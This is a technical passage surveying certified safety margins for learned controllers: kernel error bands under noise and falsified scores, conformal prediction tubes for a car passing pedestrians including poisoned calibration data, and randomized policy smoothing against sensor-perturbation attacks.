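The method needs exact scores, safe access to the whole range of settings and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It doesn't work with the squared exponential kernel, which Fiedler and colleagues used for the runs in the table above. It also needs a dense grid of up to 513 points for one parameter and 6,561 for two. It can't be used to tune a real drone, because the grid would include settings that crash it. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate. Wenzel and colleagues used it to replace a slow predictive controller for a simulated chemical reactor with a fast approximation. They estimated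 a norm of 45.96, built the approximation from 50 points and found no violation of the resulting error bound on a grid of 10,000 points.

### Other assumptions about the noise

The β in the theorem requires only a valid noise scale $R$, so the noise need not be Gaussian. $R = E$ is always valid for noise between $-E$ and $E$. If the noise is uniform over that range, $R = E/\sqrt3$ is also valid and cuts the noise part of β by 42%.

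Heavy-tailed noise may have no valid $R$. An engineer who can record the noise separately can instead use the largest sample as a limit for future noise. By the test-flight formula, she needs about 6,000 samples to claim, with 95% confidence, that the noise in all of the next 20 readings will stay within the limit with probability at least 99%. This assumes that future noise comes from the same distribution as the samples, which may not hold if an adversary chooses the noise.

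A worst-case band avoids distributions altogether. Suppose the noise has bounded energy, so that $\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2 \le \Gamma^2$. The two parts of the error are then at most $B$ times the square root of the first term in the minimisation that defined $\sigma^2(x)$, and Γ times the length of the weight vector. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines them into

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2 + \Gamma^2/\lambda^2}.$$

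This holds for every sequence of errors within the energy limit, including one that an adaptive adversary chooses. If each error is at most $E$ in size, then $\Gamma = E\sqrt t$ after $t$ trials.

With the earlier values $B$ = 10 and λ = 0.1 and errors of at most 0.01, the worst-case factor after 20 trials is 10.01, while the probabilistic β for the same data is at least 10.3. So for a short tuning run with small errors, the worst-case band is narrower as well as safer. Its noise part grows with the number of trials, so the probabilistic band is narrower in long experiments.

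For bounded errors the engineer can do better still. She can compute the highest and lowest value at $x$ of any function that has norm at most $B$ and passes within $E$ of every score. This is a convex optimisation problem, and its answer is the tightest band that these assumptions allow. But like every band in this section, it needs $B$. (Conformal methods, which come next, need neither $B$ nor a noise model, but they require exchangeable data.)

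### When someone falsifies the scores

Now suppose an attacker changes the recorded scores but not the flights themselves, which is called observation corruption. The attacker adds $c_t$ to the score of trial $t$ after seeing everything up to and including that trial's noise, subject to $\sum_t |c_t| \le C$. To limit the damage, the engineer tests each chosen setting several times. Let $u$ be the total number of trials and $u_{\min}$ the smallest number of trials at any chosen setting.

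The weights in the estimate depend only on which settings she tested, so the attack shifts the estimate by $\sum_t w_t c_t$. Repeated trials at one setting all have the same weight. The sum therefore stays the same if each $c_t$ is replaced by $\bar c_t$, the average alteration at its setting, which is at most $C/u_{\min}$ in size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big|\sum_t w_t \bar c_t\Big| \le \sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \bar c_t^{\,2}} \le \frac{\sigma(x)}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{C\sqrt u}{u_{\min}}.$$

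The bound on the weights follows from the definition of $\sigma^2(x)$, because $\lambda^2\sum_t w_t^2$ is one of its two terms. Adding this shift to the ordinary error gives the enlarged band

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \left(\beta + \frac{C\sqrt u}{\lambda\,u_{\min}}\right)\sigma(x).$$

It holds with the same probability 1 − δ as before, provided that the engineer doesn't refit the kernel to the falsified scores. It also holds against an adaptive attacker, because the original theorem already allows trials that depend on past data and the bound on the shift follows from arithmetic.

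For $u$ = 100, $u_{\min}$ = 10 and λ = 1, the extra term is $C \times 10/10 = C$. A budget of $C = 1$ adds 1 to β, and $C = 5$ adds 5. Take a setting with ten trials and no tested neighbours nearby, so that $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.30. Its estimated score is 2 points above the threshold, and β is 3:

| Budget $C$ | Factor | Lower limit relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | +1.10 |
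| 1 | 4 | +0.79 |
| 5 | 8 | −0.41 |

With a budget of 5 the engineer can no longer certify the setting, although nothing may be wrong with it.

The formula is looser than necessary, because it would hold even if the attacker could spend the full $C$ at every setting separately. Since $C$ is the total, $\sum_t \bar c_t^{\,2}$ is at most $C^2/u_{\min}$, and the extra term falls to $C/(\lambda\sqrt{u_{\min}})$. For $C = 5$ that is 1.58 instead of 5, which raises the lower limit to +0.62, so the setting still qualifies as safe. An attacker who spends all 5 points on this setting's ten trials moves its estimate by 0.45, close to the 0.48 that the sharper term allows for.

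More repetitions help as long as the attacker's budget is fixed. With 100 trials instead of 10 at each of ten settings, even the generous formula limits the shift to 0.16 points at $C = 5$, down from 1.51. This advantage disappears if the attacker can alter a fixed share of all records.

The safety claim depends on a value for $C$, which the scores can't reveal for the same reason that the wind readings in the first section couldn't reveal a constant shift. In the example, an engineer who assumes $C = 1$ has a band of 1.21 points on either side of the estimate. If the attack actually has $C = 20$, it moves the estimate by 1.82 points, so the lower limit will usually lie above the true score. SafeOpt then uses this false limit to admit neighbouring settings, and it never removes a setting that it has admitted. The next trial can therefore crash the drone, even though the attacker changes only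 the records.

LoSBO is more vulnerable to a single false record because it uses each score separately. In the drone example, raising one recorded height by 0.2 m extends the certified range from 0.25 to 0.45 on either side of the tested gain. Replacing $E$ with $E + C$ makes the proof valid again, but the engineer must know $C$ here too.

She can sometimes derive the budget $C$ from how she stores the data. If the true scores always lie between 0 and 5 and the software rejects anything outside that range, one false record can be off by at most 5. A budget of $C = 5$ then covers one completely falsified flight out of the hundred. To cover ten, she needs $C = 50$. In the example, even the sharper formula would then add almost 16 to β.

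## Conformal safety margins for a vehicle among pedestrians

The bands in the previous section depend on a number that is hard to measure, such as the norm $B$ or a slope limit. Conformal prediction needs neither, because it sets the margin for the next case from the predictor's recorded errors on past cases. This works for any predictor and any error distribution, provided that the next case is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

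When a self-driving car has to pass a pedestrian, its software predicts where the pedestrian will walk over the next few seconds. Nobody can write down the distribution of pedestrians' intentions, but an engineer can record a hundred crossings and compare each with its prediction. However, pedestrians also watch the car, so changing how it drives can change the prediction errors the engineer measured.

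### From recorded crossings to a tube

Let $\hat y_t$ be the predicted position at step $t$ and $y_t$ the actual one. The score of a crossing is its largest error at any time,

$$s = \max_{0 \le t \le T} \|\hat y_t - y_t\|_2 .$$

Split conformal prediction sorts the scores of $N$ recorded crossings that were not used to train the predictor. It sets the radius $r$ to the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of an error larger than $r$. For $N = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $r$ is the 91st smallest score.

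The paths that stay within $r$ of the prediction form a tube, and the car plans around it. If the 91st score is 0.5 m and the car must never come within 0.8 m of a person, it keeps 1.3 m from the predicted position at every step, so a pedestrian inside the tube is always at least 0.8 m away. Since the score is a maximum over time, one radius covers the entire crossing.

The guarantee follows from ranking the scores, as it did for the 20 flights in the first section. If the new crossing is exchangeable with the 100 old ones, its score is among the 91 smallest of the 101 with probability at least 91/101, or 90.1%. This argument doesn't depend on the predictor's quality, so even a predictor trained on poisoned data produces a valid tube, though probably a wide one.

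As in the flight example, the 90% is an average over sets of recordings. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the distribution of the coverage obtained from a single set. Here it is Beta(91, 10), with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 45% of sets give a tube with coverage below 90%, and about 5% give one with coverage below 85%.

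An engineer who wants 90% coverage from her own recordings, with confidence 1 − δ, needs a larger radius. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a lemma that replaces α by

$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

and takes the $\lceil N(1-\bar\alpha)\rceil$-th score. For δ = 0.05 and $N$ = 100 the correction is 0.122, which is more than α itself, so the lemma gives no finite radius. It needs at least 150 recordings. With 1,000 the correction falls to 0.039 and the lemma uses the 939th score.

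The blame for the missing radius lies with the formula, since 100 recordings are enough under the exact Beta distribution:

| Guarantee for α = 0.1 | $N$ = 100 | $N$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on average | 91st score | 901st score |
| 90% with 95% confidence, lemma | none | 939th score |
| 90% with 95% confidence, exact | 96th score | 916th score |

The difference is much larger at safety levels acceptable near people. For α = 0.001, the lemma requires about 1.5 million recordings, while the exact distribution requires 2,995, the same as the number of flawless test flights in the first section.

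### Pedestrians react to the new plan

Suppose the engineer recorded the crossings in front of a slow car that stayed far from pedestrians. The scores are small, so the planner chooses a faster path closer to the pedestrian. People now step back or hesitate, which the predictor doesn't forecast. The new crossings come from a different distribution, so the rank argument fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that when the car plans with radius $r$, it needs a radius of $0.8 - 0.1r$ metres for 90% coverage, because pedestrians deviate more when the car passes closer. A car that plans with $r = 2$ m correctly measures a required radius of 0.60 m. If it then adopts 0.60 m, the required radius rises to 0.74 m, so coverage falls below 90%.

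Freezing the controller before the final measurement avoids this. Tabbara and colleagues study a system in which a learned safety function determines when a backup controller takes over. They first calibrate the takeover threshold, acknowledging that the calibrated system may visit different states from those in the calibration data. They then collect fresh runs with the finished controller and use them to certify it. This restores exchangeability as long as nobody changes the controller afterwards. For the car, this approach would certify one fixed plan, and tightening the tube later would require a new certificate.

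### The policy update as a bounded attack

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want the car to improve while every intermediate plan stays certified. They borrow adversarially robust conformal prediction, which assumes that an adversary can move each position on the path by at most ρ. This raises the score by at most ρ, so adding ρ to the radius restores the guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the recordings and the pedestrian's path, because the argument applies to each path separately.

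In their method the "attack" is the pedestrians' reaction to the car's next plan. The car works in episodes. It repeats plan $\pi_j$ for $n_j$ crossings, computes the radius $q_j$ with the lemma above, and then updates the plan. To bound the reaction, they assume that the same pedestrian with the same intentions would follow a similar path under a similar plan. If Δ is the largest change in the car's control input at any step, no position on the pedestrian's path moves by more than $\beta_T\Delta$, where the constant $\beta_T$ limits how strongly pedestrians react. The next radius therefore has to satisfy

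$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta_T\Delta .$$

This is circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. The car can search numerically for the smallest radius that works. Alternatively, if the plan changes by at most $L_U$ per metre of radius, the engineer can set $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$ and require $r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa|r_{j+1} - r_j|$. For κ < 1 the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} \ \text{ if } q_j \le r_j, \qquad r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} \ \text{ if } q_j > r_j .$$

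A shrinking radius moves only part of the way towards the measured value. In the invented example, with κ = 0.2, the tube is wide enough at every stage. The car's radius goes from 2 m to 0.83 m, where pedestrians require 0.72 m. The next two radii are 0.736 m and 0.728 m, and the required radius settles at 0.727 m.

If the planner can find a plan that avoids the larger tube, the theorem gives each new plan coverage of at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of recordings. This confidence applies to each update separately, not to a series of updates. With δ = 0.05 per update, the union bound gives no guarantee for 20 updates together. For 95% confidence in all 20, the engineer needs δ = 0.0025 per update, which with 1,000 recordings means using the 955th score instead of the 939th.

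Convergence requires more than safety does. Let $r^*$ be the radius that reproduces itself, 0.727 m in the example, and let $\eta_j$ be the error in estimating the required radius from the recordings. Then

$$|r_{j+1} - r^*| \le \frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}|r_j - r^*| + \frac{|\eta_j|}{1-\kappa}.$$

The first factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. If the estimation errors never exceed $C$, the radius ends up within $C/(1-3\kappa)$ of $r^*$, or within $10C$ for κ = 0.3. Above 1/3 the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, but the formula still gives a safe radius as long as κ is a true bound below 1.

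### The car and the quadcopters

In the car simulation, a pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and retreats from the car at up to 1 m/s, moving faster when the car is closer. The predictor omits this retreat by design. Each episode had 1,000 five-second crossings, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Both versions of the method shrank the radius to about 0.78 m while keeping coverage at the 90% target, and the car's cost fell.

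When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues left out the added margin, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had settled. Two other rules, which never updated their measurement, stayed at about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to almost zero.

A shortfall of 24 cm lowers coverage so much because the simulated pedestrians are nearly identical. Their random movements add up to a standard deviation of only 11 cm in each direction, so a radius that is too small for one is too small for almost all. Real pedestrians vary more, so their coverage would probably fall less sharply. Leaving the tube doesn't imply a collision here, because the unpredicted movement is away from the car.

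The second simulation put one quadcopter among five others that had learned to avoid collisions. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to about 1.02 m after five, the reward for progress rose from 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%. No run had a collision, including those using the three simpler rules. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters' training. The five had been trained together, with a shared aim of avoiding collisions, to act as if every aircraft would be equally cautious, so a new plan for the first one changed their behaviour very little. The experiment used κ = 0.6, so the convergence theorem doesn't explain why the radius settled.

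The guarantee for this experiment is also weaker than the measured coverage. The experiment used the largest of the five quadcopters' 90% radii, which covers each quadcopter with probability at least 90%. This guarantees only 50% coverage for all five together, because their 10% failure probabilities may add up. Scoring each run by its largest error across all five would have guaranteed 90% joint coverage.

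### Margins for barrier and Lyapunov controllers

The same circularity appears without any pedestrians when the engineer calibrates the error of a model. A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller chooses inputs that keep $h$ from falling faster than $\gamma h$, so that $h$ can approach zero without crossing it. (A control Lyapunov function does the same job for stability, by measuring the distance to a target and making it shrink.) If the model $\hat f$ may be wrong by up to $r$, the condition becomes

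$$\langle \nabla h(x), \hat f(x,u)\rangle + \gamma h(x) \ge r\,\|\nabla h(x)\| .$$

An engineer can choose $r$ conformally, scoring each recorded run by the largest model error along it. But the choice of $r$ affects the controller, which affects the states and inputs in new runs and therefore the model error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this method fails badly. The true system is $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, the engineer's model is $\dot x = u$, and states with $x \ge 0$ are safe. The calibration runs start with $x$ between 0 and 1 and use the constant input $u = -0.3$, which increases $x$, so every run is safe.

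For runs of length 2 and α = 0.1, the calibrated margin is 1.34. With γ = 0.5, the barrier controller then applies $u = 1.34 - 0.5x$, because a positive input moves $x$ away from the edge in the model. In the real system, a positive input moves $x$ toward the edge. Starting from $x = 0.5$, the state leaves the safe region after 0.33 time units, and it eventually leaves from every other starting point too. A larger margin makes the controller push $x$ harder toward the edge.

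Their remedy is the iterative update from the earlier paper, applied to the model error. They tested it on a pendulum and on a planar robot in a maze of 17 obstacles. Coverage here is the share of runs in which the model error stayed within the margin, and the target was 90%:

| Rule | Maze margin | Maze coverage | Pendulum margin | Pendulum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 0.5271 | 98% |
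| Recalibrate without added margin | 2.336 | 87.2% | 0.5272 | 99% |
| Recalibrate with added margin | 2.380 | 99.8% | 0.5282 | 100% |

All three rules kept every maze run safe and every pendulum run stable. Without a margin, only about a quarter of the maze runs were safe and 36% of the pendulum runs were stable. So the assumption behind the simpler rules' guarantee failed in the maze, but the runs were still safe, and the constructed example remains the clearest case of actual harm.

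A quadcopter experiment showed that too large a margin can itself cause errors. Large margins made the aircraft brake sharply near obstacles, where its model was least accurate. The calibrate-once rule measured these errors and kept the margin at 0.671, which left the aircraft stuck, while the iterative rule reduced the margin until the aircraft could pass. In these experiments, κ was 0.3 for the maze, 0.6 for the quadcopter and 0.8 for the pendulum, so only the maze met the convergence condition.

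### Where the constants would come from

The 2025 paper derives $\beta_T$ from limits on how strongly each next position depends on the current situation:

$$\beta_T = \Big(L_{Yx}L_{Xu}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_{Xx}^t + L_{Yu}\Big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_{Yy}^t .$$

$L_{Yx}$ limits how much the pedestrian's next position changes per metre of change in the car's position. The other constants are defined the same way, with subscripts for the car ($X$), pedestrian ($Y$) and input ($u$). In the car simulation, if the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart, the values are $L_{Xx}$ = 1, $L_{Xu}$ = 0.1, $L_{Yu}$ = 0, $L_{Yx}$ ≈ 0.076 and $L_{Yy}$ ≈ 1.076, so $\beta_T$ ≈ 190 over 50 steps. Changing the car's speed by 1 m/s would add 190 m to the radius, although the pedestrian's retreat can make at most 10 m of difference in those five seconds.

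Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula becomes far too conservative over long horizons. They suggest estimating the constants by running the system with several radii and taking the steepest change between any two. Under certain conditions, this gives a valid bound with an additional failure probability $\delta_\beta$, which lowers the overall confidence to $1 - \delta - \delta_\beta$.

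The constant is hard to estimate for real pedestrians because the car would have to drive with small radii before anyone knows whether those radii are safe. The bound also requires comparing the same pedestrian's behavior under two plans, but each real crossing happens under only one. A simulator can replay the same intentions under both plans, but the resulting constant describes simulated pedestrians and may not hold for real ones.

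A finite constant may not exist. A pedestrian at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a slight change in the car's speed can change that decision. The planner can also switch abruptly from passing in front of the pedestrian to passing behind. The proof that $L_U$ exists covers convex planning problems with a unique solution, but staying outside a circle around a person is not a convex constraint.

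The first radius $r_0$ must be safe before the car has collected any data using it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a value large enough for any permitted plan. For the simulated pedestrian, that is about 5 m plus an allowance for noise, so the car would have to stay nearly 6 m from the predicted position, which few streets allow. An alternative is to test the first plan directly, but each test would require a person in front of the car. By the test-flight formula, 29 crossings without a violation would show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of crossings are safe.

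None of this covers a person who deliberately causes trouble. Someone who walks predictably while the car is recording and later jumps in front of it breaks exchangeability, and the added margin accounts only for reactions to the car's change of plan.

### Adaptive radii and weighted data

Adaptive conformal inference, a method from 2021, drops exchangeability and corrects itself after each error. A simple version adjusts the radius directly:

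$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if crossing $t$ left the tube and 0 otherwise. For η = 0.1 m and α = 0.1, each miss widens the tube by 9 cm and each success narrows it by 1 cm.

Suppose no score exceeds $R$. The radius shrinks whenever it is above $R$, because no crossing can then be a miss, and grows whenever it is below zero, because every crossing is then a miss. It therefore stays within a range of length $R + \eta$. Summing the updates over $n$ crossings shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most $(R+\eta)/(\eta n)$. With $R$ = 5 m, this bound is 5 percentage points after 1,000 crossings and 0.5 after 10,000. The argument makes no probabilistic assumptions, so the bound holds even against an adaptive adversary.

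But the bound applies to the average over time, so the misses can all come together. An adversary who waits until the radius has fallen to 1 m can cause 45 misses in a row before the radius exceeds 5 m. A correct error rate over the year does not protect a person who is in front of the car during those misses. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) likewise write that adaptive methods generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for control.

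Giving recent data more weight is another response to drift. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, fly a 38-gram quadcopter around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. They consider exchangeability too strong an assumption, because successive errors are correlated and the wind changes, so they give each error less weight than the next newer one, by a constant factor. For α = 0.1, any factor below 0.9 leaves no finite radius. They state the usual 1 − α coverage for the weighted interval, but that can't hold for every change in the wind, because a new gust could make all earlier errors irrelevant, however they are weighted.

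### Changing the policy only as far as the data allow

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a controller moves from a policy known to be safe towards a better but untested one. Both policies choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method can therefore estimate the new policy's risk from the safe policy's data, weighting each recorded outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose the action that led to it.

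Suppose the safe car brakes late in 10% of encounters, and that late braking leads to a violation 20% of the time and early braking 1% of the time. The overall risk is 2.9%. A new policy that brakes late in 40% of encounters would have a risk of 8.6%. If the user tolerates a risk of 5%, the car may brake late in at most 21% of encounters, about twice as often as before.

In practice the car has to estimate these risks, and picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favour candidates whose risk the data understate. Prinster and colleagues therefore start at the safe policy, move towards the bold one, and stop at the last candidate before one fails to meet the tolerance after a conservative correction. This bounds the expected loss, averaged over the calibration data. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, so its use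 for driving is speculative.

With this method, the engineer would need no Lipschitz constants if pedestrians respond to each action of the car in a fixed way, because the recorded outcomes already include their reactions. The method assumes that the environment stays the same, which would be false if people learned over time that these cars always yield. It also needs overlap between the policies, because the data contain no outcomes for actions that the safe policy never takes. Finally, weights multiply over a sequence of actions, so a few recordings would dominate the estimate. For example, if a policy is 10% more likely than the safe policy to choose the recorded action at each of 50 steps, that run gets a weight of 117.

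### Altered calibration data

An attacker who edits the recorded scores can make the tube too narrow without tampering with the car. With 100 recordings, replacing the four largest scores with zeros moves the original 87th-smallest score into 91st place, and average coverage falls from 90.1% to 86.1%.

If the engineer knows that at most $m$ recordings are false, she can use the score $m$ places further up. Altering $m$ scores moves any rank by at most $m$ places, so the $(91+m)$-th altered score is never smaller than the 91st true one. The attacker may have seen all the data, and the original guarantee still holds. The price is a wider tube, and the attacker can widen it further by inserting large scores. If pedestrians deviate from the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each direction, the typical radii are:

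| False recordings allowed for | Score used | Radius if nobody cheats | Largest radius an attacker can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91st | 0.65 m | 0.65 m |
| 2 | 93rd | 0.68 m | 0.71 m |
| 4 | 95th | 0.71 m | 0.84 m |
| 9 | 100th | 0.91 m | unlimited |

With five or more false recordings, an attacker can make the radius arbitrarily large and stop the car. If there are ten or more, the engineer has no finite radius to choose.

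Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, protect image classifiers in another way. For a classifier, a prediction set is a list of labels that should include the correct one. They divide the calibration data into disjoint subsets, compute a prediction set from each, and keep the labels that enough of the sets contain. The attacker may insert, delete or relabel a limited number of images, and changing an image counts as one deletion and one insertion. Each insertion, deletion or relabeling affects one subset and therefore at most one prediction set.

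With ten subsets and α = 0.1, a label needs eight votes to enter the list. A label that all ten sets contain survives any two alterations, and one that no set contains needs at least eight alterations to enter. Separate classifiers that vote protect the training data similarly. Using more subsets makes the method tolerate more alterations, but it also makes each subset smaller and its threshold less accurate. At α = 0.1, a subset needs at least nine data points to exclude any label.

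Scholten and Günnemann state that the vote keeps average coverage at 1 − α on clean data. They calculate the required number of votes as if the votes were independent, which is not quite right because every vote concerns the same new case. For pedestrians, with ten subsets of 99 crossings, the eight-vote rule selects the third-smallest of the ten radii and gives an average coverage of about 88% instead of 90%. For a single radius, moving up the ranking is simpler and keeps the full 90%.

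Both defences require a limit on the number of false recordings. If that number grows with the data set, the share of false recordings must stay below α. The engineer can tolerate several false recordings in a hundred at 90% coverage, but at 99.9% coverage, ten among 10,000 are enough to leave her without a finite radius.

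## Certified policies when sensor readings are perturbed

Besides falsifying calibration records before the car sets off, an attacker can falsify sensor readings while it is driving, so that the controller reacts to a state the car isn't in. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good outcomes) are vulnerable to this because many are neural networks whose output can change abruptly after a tiny change in the input. Randomized smoothing protects them by having the controller add random noise to every reading, which masks small falsifications. It requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

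At step $t$ the sensors report $y_t$, the attacker adds $e_t$, and the controller adds fresh normal noise $n_t$ with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The policy then acts on $y_t + e_t + n_t$. This is observation corruption, so the physical state responds only to the action that the policy chooses. The attacker may spread the falsification over the episode in any way that respects a total budget $B$:

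$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|e_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

Suppose the smoothed policy succeeds in an unattacked episode with probability at least $p$. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under every attack within the budget it still succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. "Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, such as a landing without a crash. For $p = 0.95$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.645. A budget of σ leaves Φ(0.645), or 0.74, and a budget of 2σ leaves Φ(−0.355), or 0.36.

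| Success without attack | $B = 0.5\sigma$ | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ | $B = 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

More noise makes a given falsification smaller relative to σ, but it also makes the policy's own job harder and lowers $p$.

### Where the bound comes from

For a single reading of one number, the noise without an attack follows a bell curve centred on zero, and an attack moves the centre by at most $B$. The policy succeeds on a set of noise values with probability $p$ under the original curve. The shape of this set is unknown, so the proof is based on the worst possible set.

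If the attack moves the curve to the right, the most fragile set consists of all values below a cutoff, because those values lose the most probability proportionally. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), which gives the best way to tell two distributions apart. For the set to have probability $p$, the cutoff must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After the shift, the noise falls below it with probability $\Phi((\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p) - B)/\sigma)$, which is the bound. A policy that succeeds exactly when the noise is below the cutoff attains this bound, so no better one is possible without further assumptions about the policy or the system.

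With many coordinates, the Gaussian distribution is equally wide in every direction, so only the length of the shift matters. Researchers had already used this argument to certify image classifiers.

### An attacker who reacts

A classifier receives one image with one fixed perturbation, but an attacker can adapt during an episode. Suppose the first noisy reading makes a drone brake. The attacker sees the braking, infers something about the noise, and uses that to choose the next perturbation. The second perturbation now depends on the first noise value, so the two noisy readings together no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution, and the proof for image classifiers doesn't apply.

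An attacker who can react during an episode can do much more damage than one who has to plan in advance. Suppose that only one of 100 readings is critical, that it comes at a different step in each episode, and that the policy handles it correctly 95% of the time. With a budget of σ, an attacker who plans in advance does best by spreading it evenly, at σ/10 per reading, which leaves the success probability at 94% or more. An attacker who recognises the critical moment can use the whole budget on it and lower the probability to 74%.

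That is exactly the bound, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no adaptive attacker can go below it. They first remove any random choices by the attacker, since at least one outcome of those choices must be as harmful as the average. Then they work backwards from the last step. Once everything before it has happened, the last falsification is a fixed shift, and its worst-case damage depends on its length but not on its direction. Shifts of length $c$ and $b$ at two successive steps therefore do no more worst-case damage than one shift of length $\sqrt{c^2 + b^2}$ at the earlier step. Repeating this merges the whole attack into a single shift of length $B$ at the first reading, where the simple argument applies. (A real attacker may still do best by waiting. The merged attack is only a device for calculating the worst case over all policies and systems.)

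The guarantee holds if the attacker knows all past noise, but not if the attacker can predict the noise that the controller is about to add. Suppose a policy fails when the noise is more than 1.96σ from zero, so that $p = 0.95$. An attacker who can predict the controller's random numbers can always push towards the nearer edge. With a budget of σ, the policy then succeeds only if the noise is within 0.96σ of zero. The probability of this is 0.66, which is below the certified 0.74, so the random number generator also needs protection.

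### Test episodes and the attacker's budget

The engineer doesn't know $p$, so she estimates it from unattacked episodes with the noise on. The test-flight formula from the first section converts the number of failures into a lower limit on $p$. Suppose 95% of the episodes succeed and she wants 95% confidence. With 100 episodes, the limit is 0.898 and the certificate for $B = \sigma$ is 0.61, compared with 0.74 if $p$ were known to be 0.95. With 10,000 episodes, the limit is 0.946 and the certificate is 0.73.

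The failure probability δ covers only this sampling error, because the bound holds for every attack within the budget. The same lower limit on $p$ therefore works for all attacks and all budgets. But more testing can't make up for a larger budget. Even if $p$ were known to be exactly 0.95, the bound would certify only 0.74 at $B = \sigma$.

Many reinforcement-learning problems have a numerical reward instead of a yes-or-no outcome. If the total reward $R$ is never negative, its mean is the area under the curve $P(R \ge x)$, and applying the bound at every threshold $x$ gives

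$$\mathbb{E}[R \text{ under attack}] \;\ge\; \int_0^\infty \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(R \ge x)) - B/\sigma\big)\,dx.$$

Suppose a policy always earns at least 100 points and earns 200 in 95% of episodes. If $B = \sigma$, the certified mean is 100 + 100 × 0.74 = 174 points, ignoring sampling error.

This calculation needs a guarantee that holds for all thresholds at once, which the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides. With probability at least 1 − δ, the curve measured from $m$ episodes is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ of the true curve at every threshold. For 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.014, which would lower the 0.74 in the example to 0.70. When there are only 200 thresholds, Kumar and colleagues instead apply the test-flight formula to each with a failure probability of δ/200, which gives slightly better certificates.

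### Policy smoothing in games and control problems

The 2021 experiments used four standard simulations, with 10,000 episodes each and 95% confidence. In Cartpole, the policy must keep a pole balanced on a cart for 200 steps. In Mountain Car, it must get an underpowered car to a hilltop within 999 steps. The other two were the Atari games Freeway, cut off after 250 steps, and Pong, cut off after the first goal. In both, the policy received images of 84 × 84 pixels.

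Kumar and colleagues also built an attack that saves its budget for the steps where a wrong action would reduce the reward most. At some budgets in Cartpole and one-goal Pong, the reward certified for the smoothed policy against every attack was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under this one. The smoothed policies earned much more under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Attacking a smoothed policy is hard because each action depends on noise that the attacker can't see.

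The method failed on a full game of Pong, in which the first player to score 21 goals wins. The certificate covers a worst case in which one falsified reading spoils everything that follows, but the rounds of Pong are nearly independent. Suppose a policy wins 95% of unattacked rounds, and the attacker makes an attack of length σ in each of 21 rounds. The policy still wins at least 74% of those rounds and is almost certain to win the match. But the attack's total length is $\sqrt{21}\,\sigma$, or about 4.6σ. At that length, the method could certify only about a 12% chance of winning the match, even if the policy had won all 10,000 test matches. The same problem would affect any long mission made up of separate tasks.

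### Certifying single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, allow the attacker a falsification of length up to ε at every step, which is a total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ over $H$ steps. They study policies that estimate a value for each available action and choose the highest. Their first certificate covers one action at a time. The controller averages the estimated values over many noisy copies of the reading before it chooses, and the choice can't change as long as the falsification is shorter than

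$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big).$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. For $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, the radius $r$ is 0.26σ.

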